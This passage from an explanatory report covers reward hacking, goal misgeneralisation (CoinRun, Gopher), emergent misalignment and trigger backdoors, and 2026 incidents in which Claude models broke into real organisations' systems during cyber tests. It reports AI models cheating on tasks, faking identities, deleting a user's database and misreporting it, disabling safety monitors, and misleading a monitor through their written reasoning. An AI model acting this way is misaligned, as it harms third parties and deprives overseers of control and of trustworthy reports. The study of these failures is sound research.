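| A request to keep to the methods the designer had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A claim that the work will help Alzheimer's research, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

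The percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests few runs, so the differences may be due to chance. None of the additions came close to stopping the behaviour. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers behind CheatBench, told IT Brew in 2026 that plain instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep it under control. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but a model that obeys a ban on one shortcut may still use another that the ban doesn't cover.

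Changing the instructions during training can limit the wider damage from reward hacking. Anthropic found that models which learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human approval removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, worked better. A model that exploits a loophole is then following instructions, so it doesn't learn to defy them. Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why this works, and that it has gaps. It also doesn't stop the reward hacking, so developers still have to repair the task.

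A third approach is to check whether the agent did what the person wanted, as well as whether the result passed. Usually another AI model reads the agent's reasoning and actions and flags anything suspicious. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, so reading the reasoning alone isn't enough. Penalising models in training for what the monitor flags can also backfire, because they may learn to hide the reasoning and keep cheating. The Qwen developers reduced cheating by watching for particular patterns of activity and penalising them, but did not eliminate it.

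When agents work in teams, a cheat may also spread before anyone catches it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Of the agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. When agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again. A firm that runs many complaints agents from a shared log would therefore need to delete the bad example as well as reopen the files.

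## What goes wrong when a goal is learned badly?

A system can learn the wrong goal even from a task with no loopholes. In goal misgeneralisation, the training reward is correct, but several goals would earn it, and the system learns one that a person would not have picked.

One way to tell a badly learned goal from a badly stated one is to check the training reward. The boat that circled a lagoon for points had a badly stated goal, and it did well on its reward. An agent with a badly learned goal does badly even on the reward that trained it, once conditions change. The complaints agent that had learned to shorten queues would have stopped earning its training reward in the firm's real software.

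### The coin at the end of the level

In the simple video game CoinRun, a character starts on the left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. For *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin was the only source of reward, and it was always at the far right.

The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran to the end of the level and picked up the coin only by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) later repeated the test with 50,000 new levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a program that kept heading right and jumped at random.

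To state the failure exactly, let R be the reward for getting the coin and R′ an imaginary reward for reaching the right-hand end. Let π be the agent's policy, and let π(R) and π(R′) be the best policies for R and R′.

- In the training levels, π ≈ π(R) ≈ π(R′).
- In the new levels, π ≈ π(R′), which is no longer close to π(R).

As with the smoker, several rewards fitted the agent's behaviour, but here more varied levels can teach an agent to go for the coin. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the training levels. As this share rose, the agents ran past the coin less often. A commenter on the researchers' forum post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), read their graph as showing that 2% was enough to cut these failures to about a third. The commenter also noticed that agents died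 or got stuck more often as the training levels became more varied.

### The simplest rule for whom?

Training data is usually consistent with more than one goal, so which goal a system learns depends on its inductive biases, its tendencies to learn some rules rather than others. A machine that is structured differently from a person can learn the wrong goal because the rule that is simplest for it may not be the simplest for a person.

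Koch and colleagues suspect that the agent learned to go right because "move as far right as possible" is a very simple rule for a system that controls a character by choosing moves. A person starting the game already knows that coins are worth having, but the agent had no experience outside the game and had encountered the coin only as a patch of yellow near the end.

The agent had two parts, which had in effect learned different wrong goals. The part that estimated how much reward was coming had learned "reach the wall". Its estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference. The part that chose moves had learned "go right". When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times.

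In another test, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow gem in a maze, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went for the star. This would be the wrong choice if its makers wanted gems, but a person who had only been rewarded for finding the yellow gem, and never told that gems were the goal, would also have to guess. The result is better evidence of ambiguous training than of an agent that reasons differently from people.

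People are arguably a case of goal misgeneralisation. Koch and colleagues point out that evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet most of us don't try to have as many as possible. We want friendship, love and food, which used to go along with having descendants. Our taste for rich food was useful when food was scarce but now often makes us ill.

### "What's 6?"

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave a definition that covers any learning system, including ones that don't use reinforcement learning. It has three conditions for a system in a new situation:

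- It could do the intended task there, perhaps after a little extra tuning.
- Its behaviour doesn't fit the intended goal.
- Its behaviour does fit some other goal.

A system can be said to have a wrong goal even if it doesn't represent that goal internally or want to reach it. A wrong goal differs from ordinary failure because the system still acts skilfully. In one experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and learned to do so by following an expert. When researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is ordinary failure. When they replaced the expert with a guide that always went in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it from one penalty to the next. It could observe the penalties, and would have done better by standing still.

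Researchers also found this problem in Gopher, an early language model. Their prompt contained ten example sums, such as "j + o − 6", each with exactly two unknowns. In each example, the computer asked for the unknowns and then gave the answer. When given "6 + 2", Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. The prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, but the examples also fitted the rule "ask something first". A person would not need an example with no unknowns to see that there was nothing to ask.

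### From insecure code to praise for dictators

Today's language models know much more than Gopher did, but narrow training can still change them in unintended ways. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 after they trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that a model trained this way began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code.

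The model gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and in 6% on 48 they had fixed in advance. As a control, they trained a model on nearly the same text, but with requests for insecure code to use in a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. They also trained a model to write insecure code only after a particular trigger. That model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, as Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) note in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, so a safety test without the trigger would have missed the problem.

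The researchers trained the model on bad answers on purpose, so this isn't goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense. But as in goal misgeneralisation, the training examples fit more than one lesson. Here they fit both "write insecure code" and "be malicious", and the model moved some way towards the broader one.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) showed that the effect extends well beyond code. The researchers wrote correct and incorrect advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on each set. Only the incorrect advice produced broad misalignment, and it did so in all eight subjects. After training on bad car advice, a model asked for quick ways to make money suggested robbing a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. The effect also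 appeared in reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, even though the model then had only scores to learn from.

Wang and colleagues found milder effects with more realistic training. A model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks showed no broad misalignment, but it did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

### Spillovers that nobody aimed at

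Training data doesn't have to be harmful to make a model misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can happen when a model is trained on a dataset in which an assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with ugly associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned. This case is even harder for a person to understand, since someone who studied those numbers would presumably learn nothing about how to behave.

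Hunter and colleagues looked for such spillovers by training three models on 24 traits, one at a time, with 50 examples of each, and then measuring all the other traits. Training for cooperation raised the models' willingness to help with harmful requests by 0.84, where 1 is roughly one standard deviation. Training them to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10.

Some of this has little to do with the trait being trained. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, became more compliant with harmful requests by 0.56 on average, whatever the trait. It was drifting back towards its state before its developers taught it to be an assistant. The study ran each combination only once and relied on one AI judge, so the individual figures are less certain than the general pattern.

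### Would people generalise in the same way?

The direct test would be to train people on a narrow lesson and see what else changed. None of these studies did that, but two compared models with the way traits go together in people.

Psychologists know, for example, that people who score high on narcissism also tend to score high on some other unpleasant traits. Hunter and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 use such findings to forecast which traits would move together in the models. The table shows how well this and other forecasts ranked the spillovers the researchers measured, where 1 is a perfect match.

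| Forecast based on | Correlation with the measured spillover |
|---|---|
| The same training on other models | 0.71 |
| The average drift under training for other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best attempts | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The models' predictions about themselves | 0.24 |

Models therefore resemble each other in this respect much more than they resemble people. Based on human psychology, we would expect a more cooperative character to also be more agreeable and caring, but the models became less agreeable and caring as they became more cooperative. The comparison is indirect, though, because traits that go together across a population need not change together in one person.

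Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, found a closer match between models and antisocial people. They measured narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism in 318 people, along with their moral choices and willingness to deceive. Then they trained leading models on as few as 36 items from personality questionnaires. The models' behaviour shifted well beyond the questionnaires, in ways that closely mirrored the antisocial people. Unlike insecure code, however, this training data directly described a human personality.

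According to *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024), people tend to generalise through a few abstract concepts that carry over to new areas, while statistical AI relies on patterns in data and can fail on tasks too far from its training. This contrast describes CoinRun better than emergent misalignment, in which a model carries something as abstract as malice from programming to politics.

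### Learning a character

Emergent misalignment may resemble human reasoning more than it seems to. One explanation is that the model draws on the many characters in its pretraining text, including villains, and infers which kind would write the data it is being trained on. Someone who keeps slipping security holes into other people's code is probably not a nice person, so the training strengthens a nasty character, along with that character's other habits. This would also explain why it made a difference when the insecure code was requested for a security course, since a teacher has a good reason to write such code.

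Wang and colleagues found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They compared its internal features before and after the bad training and identified the ten, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the badly trained versions. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the source of similar features in four open models and found stories about villains and domination. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

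Nadaf contrasts this explanation with a more mundane one, in which the broad change is a side effect of adjusting weights that happen to serve several purposes. To test them, he took a 14-billion-weight model before any bad training and had it process the same text as the words of a reckless speaker and then of a cautious one. The difference in the model's internal activity was much the same for four unrelated subjects, including code. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects also caused more misalignment than adding up the separate effects could explain, as one would expect if each subject gives the model further evidence about the author.

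His results for the security course support the character explanation less well. The first training step moved the model slightly further towards misalignment when the insecure code was plain than when the same code was framed as teaching material. But after training, the models trained on the teaching material gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for those trained on the plain code. The control result that made the original finding striking may not hold for smaller models.

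Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model switches character. They trained several models on four kinds of bad data and tested them on 822 prompts. The closer a prompt was to the training data in the original model's internal activity, the more evil the answer was after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. They found no such trend in models that were only told to play an evil character. An internal direction that controlled misalignment in one model could have the opposite effect in a model trained on different data.

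They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which probably makes the trend look cleaner than it is. Their AI judge also agreed only moderately with human raters (correlation 0.60). Still, other work is consistent with their result. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards.

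The two accounts can both be partly right, because a character might take over more fully in situations that resemble the ones in which the model learned it. The model seems to differ from people most in which situations it treats as similar. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same content in a different format, for instance by turning bad medical advice into Python functions, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average, though a person would consider the advice just as bad.

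The character explanation also leaves a puzzling difference between models and people. A human reader of the insecure code might well conclude that its author was malicious, but copying it wouldn't normally make the reader malicious too. According to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), earlier work found that harmful training moves a model more easily towards being bad in general than towards being bad in one subject. A person paid to write bad code would surely find it easier to limit the bad behaviour to the code.

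### Remedies and what they cost

More varied training is the best-tested remedy for a badly learned goal, as the CoinRun levels show. The developers of the complaints agent might need to include the button that closes any file in only a few of its practice inboxes, but they would first have to realise that the button mattered.

Another approach is to have the system detect that its goal is ambiguous. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 of the new CoinRun levels without any reward. Their algorithm, ACE, then produced two candidate goals, and a person chose the right one by looking at a picture illustrating each.

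| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Heading right and jumping at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.70% |

The gain is real, but the best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. ACE is also the researchers' own proprietary product, and a game with two obvious candidate goals is an easy test.

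A small amount of good data seems to greatly reduce emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice lowered the rate to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such quick recoveries. It also found that models recovered almost at once, but traced most of the effect to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths were evened out, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

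Developers can also check the data beforehand. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, the share of bad examples needed to produce misalignment ranged from 25% to 75%, depending on the subject. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% were bad, before any misaligned answers appeared, so it could serve as an early warning.

Throughout training, Nadaf blocked the pattern he had found, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random pattern of the same size did nothing. But blocking his pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the method would be of little use to a developer who wanted to teach that behaviour without the misalignment. Editing the weights after training did not remove the tendency to give misaligned answers.

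Inoculation prompting, which limited the damage from reward hacking, changes the request but not the answers, much as the security course example did. Hunter and colleagues report its inventors' explanation that a bad answer is less surprising when the prompt asks for it, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. If that is right, the method's success depends on the model treating the request as an excuse for the bad answer, which Nadaf's smaller model did not reliably do.

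## Has a misreading by an AI system caused real harm?

Yes, although people dispute how honest the misreading was. Between January and July 2026, four of Anthropic's Claude models broke into the computer systems of real organisations during security tests that should have had no internet connection. For most of that time, all four wrote in their reasoning that their targets were part of the test.

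The tests were capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. They were the same kind of hunt for hidden text that AISI uses. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the instructions did not limit where the model could look. The models ran without the filters that stop the public versions from carrying out cyberattacks. The table follows Anthropic's assessment of September 2026.

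| Model | What it took the outside systems to be | What it did to them | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | Published malicious code that 15 outside systems ran, then used leaked login details to enter a security company's database | The session ran out of time |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | Copied users' data and deleted an account | It lost access |
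| An unreleased research model | A sealed copy of the internet | Broke into one company's systems | It recognised the company as real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | Took over a machine and read one person's private details | It used up its allowance of text |

The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its practice target unreachable. It tried to end the task eight times, but a second configuration mistake kept the command from working.

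Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, and the fourth while gathering more transcripts for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Two of the victims had not noticed the attacks until Anthropic contacted them. In SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko says that if a victim of such an attack files a criminal complaint, prosecutors must investigate.

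### Three readings of the evidence

Mythos 5 reached the internet early in its run and saw many signs that the internet access was real. It wrote that the sign-up page of a public software library "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it wrote that publishing its code there would be a real attack and unacceptable, but then decided that it was probably in a simulation. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it decided this because it did not recognise the authorities that vouched for the websites' security, which were genuine, and because the computers' date was in 2026. When security scanners installed its code, it assumed they were scripted characters.

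A language model's knowledge ends with its training data, so it can take today's date as proof that a scenario is invented, a mistake few people would make. Other clues that the situation was real didn't depend on knowing the date. To publish the code, Mythos 5 needed an email address, for which it needed a phone number, and it went looking for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. Anthropic thinks a human player who had to go to such lengths would have realized that this was no longer just an exercise.

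Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. After about 1,800 actions against its practice target, it found a real company with almost the same name and wrote that the site and its users were real. It continued because it could reach the company from the test network and the names matched, which it took to mean that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers later interrupted copies of the run to ask questions, the model said the company was real 89% of the time and that it had permission 75% of the time. When asked who had given permission, it acknowledged every time that its actions were not allowed.

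The research model's practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours. While searching for it, the model reached the internet and, unlike Mythos 5, paused to investigate. After about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of deliberation, it concluded that somebody had built a replica of the entire internet. It then assumed that the machines near its old target belonged to other contestants and attacked them. Several hundred actions later, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of bounds and stopped.

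### Rerunning the past with different evidence

To test what the model would have done if the evidence had been different, Anthropic's researchers cut the transcripts off at critical moments, edited what the model had just seen, and let it continue many times. Another AI model graded the results.

| Model | What the researchers added or changed | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the software library was real | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before (45%) |
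| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the code by that route |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | It went on in 67%, against 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | It went on in 23%, almost always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | It never went on |
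| Research model | An invented name in place of the real company's | It never stopped, against 5.5% with the real name |
| Research model | A sentence in its own reasoning saying that the situation was real | It always stopped |

Evidence that the site was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote far more than what it did, which suggests that it did not attack only because it took the site for a simulation. Even after an outright statement that the site was real, the model looked for a simulated place to upload the code in 22% of the reruns. Opus 4.7 acted more consistently with its reasoning, since it had never denied that the company was real and it responded to being told that it lacked permission.

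In July, Anthropic presented the research model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign. That decision now looks lucky, because when the model was rerun from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it independently had a 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, its chance of stopping within a hundred would be 1 − 0.945^10, or about 43%. But runs that continue past the first ten actions may never stop, and Anthropic doesn't know which is true. In another test, the researchers offered the model a way to give up without penalty, and it accepted every time within four turns of losing its target.

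Reminders also lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when it had just read a reminder of the exercise's limits, and in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

### Fresh copies and private notes

Another test checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs at all. The researchers showed new copies of the model each result from the original run, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly labelled only 1% that way during the run. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31%.

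All copies of a model have had the same training, so a general habit of suspecting a simulation can't explain the gap. Part of the gap may still be reasonable, because the model in the original run had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, and a sensible person told the same would also have discounted some of the signs.

That excuse doesn't explain how Mythos 5's answers changed during the run. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the upload, it answered yes about 88% of the time. That figure fell to about 15% within 200 actions and was near zero when the model published the code, even though evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating.

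Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 13% of the time when asked in the ordinary way and 27% of the time when told that the operators would not read its answer. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%.

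Anthropic also looked for doubts that the model had not written down, using a tool that translates its internal activity into ordinary sentences. Of 234 actions for which the model, in its reasoning, called the environment simulated, the tool produced descriptions of a real environment in 44. Such tools can invent things, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Some descriptions had the model building a justification for continuing, but the model was writing out an argument for continuing, so the tool may just have been describing that text.

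### Replaying the incident in a simulation

To learn whether the behaviour was typical, Anthropic built practice tasks on a realistic simulated internet. The tasks could be solved only by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 12%.

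The exact rates mean little because the AI system running the tests was trying to draw out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often ordinary users set impossible tasks. The comparison between models is more informative. In every harmful run, the model had written that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 called the whole environment simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots.

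The models in this test were right that the people were fake. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that harms people only when it sincerely thinks they are fake from one that decides they are fake whenever it needs to harm them.

### From honest mistake to biased reasoning

Anthropic gave its first account on 30 July, six days after it found the incidents. It said they were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, since the models had been told they were offline and had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic still thought the false statement about internet access had contributed, but it also identified two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to keep a convenient belief. The other was recklessness,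 a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

By 9 September, the reruns and other tests had led Anthropic to call the behaviour misaligned. The company said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude had said. Outside researchers had made the same objection to the July account. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin also criticised the company for a letter to Congress, which it later walked back. The letter, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, said that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration".

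The July account relied on the chain of thought, and the later tests show why that was tempting and why it failed. Written reasoning affects what a model does; inserting one sentence was enough to make the research model stop every time. But the text also depends on what the model has already done and is trying to finish, so "this is a simulation" can accurately reflect the model's reasoning and still be a poor guide to how it weighed the evidence.

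Suppose the complaints agent writes "customer seems satisfied" before it closes each file. The manager can't tell from the note whether the agent misread the email or wrote the note to shorten the queue. He could give the same emails to a fresh copy of the agent that has no queue to clear. If the copy recognises the angry customers, the first agent was able to recognise them too.

The same reasoning can mislead other AI systems. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, and the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, apparently because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers showed it only the actions and their results, without the reasoning, it flagged about half.

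### A second case with the same model

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate case, discovered when the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test on 28 July 2026. This time the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. After failing at its assigned task, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model had written that the site was probably "genuinely real", but it still seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise.

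In a follow-up described in The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people despite warnings*, AISI researchers edited a summary of the model's actions so far to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attack did not fall, and the model often agreed that going ahead would be harmful before doing so anyway. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed that transcript from one point, Mythos 5 attacked 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

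These results look worse than those from the first case, where a direct statement that the system was real stopped the upload. The placement of the warning may explain some of the difference. In the first case, the warning came right before the model's next action, and reminders became much less effective within a few turns.

AISI also found that Mythos 5 wrongly called real targets simulated but never mistook simulated targets for real ones. Someone who was merely confused would probably make both errors, unless experience had taught them to expect simulations.

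### What training may have taught

Mythos 5 had good reason to expect simulations, since many of Anthropic's training tasks use mock websites and applications. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement learning episodes, it did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying that nothing was real. In one, it had no payment card of its own, so it bought a ticket with a colleague's, correctly assuming that the card was fake. Like the rule that the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, the assumption that nothing is real was accurate throughout training but became dangerous outside it.

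Anthropic did not find a single cause, and such episodes became rarer as Mythos 5's training went on, so the rewards were probably not strengthening the habit. The decision to leave out certain other training tasks seems to have mattered more. These tasks were impossible for a legitimate reason, and Anthropic rewarded the model only for accepting this. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. Employees found the version without them more usable, and Anthropic released that one, which it now considers a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1.

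### How independent is the evidence?

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the models. Its September finding went against its own interest, which makes it more believable than the July one, but outsiders have not yet been able to check it fully. In September METR agreed to investigate all four break-ins, with access to transcripts and staff. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic covered the speed of the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the hacking inquiry is separate. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's August risk report for METR, but it relied on that document alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

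### Overreach in ordinary work

Agents also exceed their instructions on ordinary tasks. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported in July 2025 that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database after he told it to make no more changes. The agent then told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored.

Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes another case, in which Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to create and run examples of how to interact with web pages. The model found a page about an unsolved murder, made up a tip and sent it to the police through the form. The police system filed it as spam. The instructions had ruled out several sensitive actions but had not mentioned submitting forms, though a person would have known not to submit this one. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety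 monitors* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described an agent that had taken a routine instruction as permission to switch off security alerts.

The largest collection of such cases, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 44. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and deceived someone about it, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the record, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught them all.

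The collection can't show how common misreadings are. It includes only cases where an agent deliberately acted against the user's wishes, so it leaves out innocent misunderstandings. METR picked 18 of the cases from its own tests because they were interesting. It took another 21 from Anthropic's published safety documents, a number that partly reflects how much Anthropic publishes. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, graded how serious each case was.

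### The warning from ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. In their view, the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what would count as success. In a famous example from that period, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Admirers thought she had invented a name for the swan, but she may have been naming the water and the bird separately.

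The warning applies well to a striking line from a transcript, and to much of METR's collection. It applies less to the reruns, which compare the same model under different conditions and give numbers that could have come out the other way. The reruns support the claim that how Mythos 5 interpreted a sign depended on what it had already done, which could be true without any motive. "Motivated reasoning" also implies that the model wanted to continue, and there is less evidence for that. Anthropic did not find that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

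The July account was open to the same objection, since it also read a state of mind into a transcript, though a more innocent one. Having an AI read the transcripts doesn't remove the problem. When METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, it had too little time to read everything and relied heavily on OpenAI's own models. Readers discussing the *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* pointed out a footnote about one of these AI analysts. The analyst had summarised an episode in which an agent used stolen login details to submit malicious code under a harmless description, but its summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second AI analyst to check, and the second replied that the first might have been too harsh.

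## Is the danger that AI misunderstands people or that it does not care?

In July 2026 Anthropic attributed its models' break-ins mainly to a misunderstanding, but by September it no longer did. Researchers had been arguing for more than a decade about which kind of explanation to expect, mostly using imaginary machines as examples.

Some argue that an AI system clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to know what people meant. Their opponents agree, but reply that knowing what people meant gives the system no reason to do it. In this debate, a system "cares" about what someone meant if finding out changes what it does, whether or not it has feelings.

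### Too clever to misread us

In one well-known story, engineers build an all-powerful machine to maximise human pleasure, and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, calls such stories incoherent because a machine that could overpower humanity would have to understand people very well, yet this one supposedly thinks kindness could mean drugging them against their will.

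Loosemore quotes the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who made the same complaint in 2006 about Yudkowsky's example of an AI system that seeks out smiling human faces and ends up filling the galaxy with microscopic smileys. Hibbard replied that a machine able to control a galaxy should be able to tell a smiley from a person. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell have made similar arguments.

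Loosemore then considers what the machine would do if its programmers objected to the drip. It would know that its concepts are imprecise, that its probabilities could be wrong and that it had cut some calculations short to save time. It should therefore suspect that its plan came from a mistake. To carry on, it would have to assume that its conclusions could not be wrong, which Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He thinks a clever machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to remove it.

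He blames the stories on one style of engineering, in which a machine reasons by strict logic from a written goal, so a single bad line can ruin everything. In a human brain, many weak considerations affect each decision at once. Language models are closer to the brain in this respect, and they rarely take instructions as literally as the machine with the drip.

But the argument about infallibility doesn't distinguish errors of fact from errors in the goal. Evidence can't prove a goal false, because a goal isn't a prediction. If the programmers tell the machine that they never wanted the drip, it can believe them completely. But if its only goal is pleasure, it will use that fact only if doing so helps to produce more pleasure.

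### The genie that knows

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made this reply in a 2013 essay about a genie that knows what its owner wants but doesn't care. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes the essay's central passages.

Bensinger objected to the obvious remedy of making "do what I mean" the system's goal. He expected a dangerous system to begin as a simpler program that improves itself. The programmers would have to write its goal at the start, before they understood human values well enough to define them and before the program was clever enough to help. By the time it could understand "do what I mean" perfectly, it would already be pursuing whatever goal they had written.

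### Any goal with any intelligence

Bostrom had made the general version of this argument in 2012, calling it the orthogonality thesis. It holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently, like the two axes of a graph. More or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. There are a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

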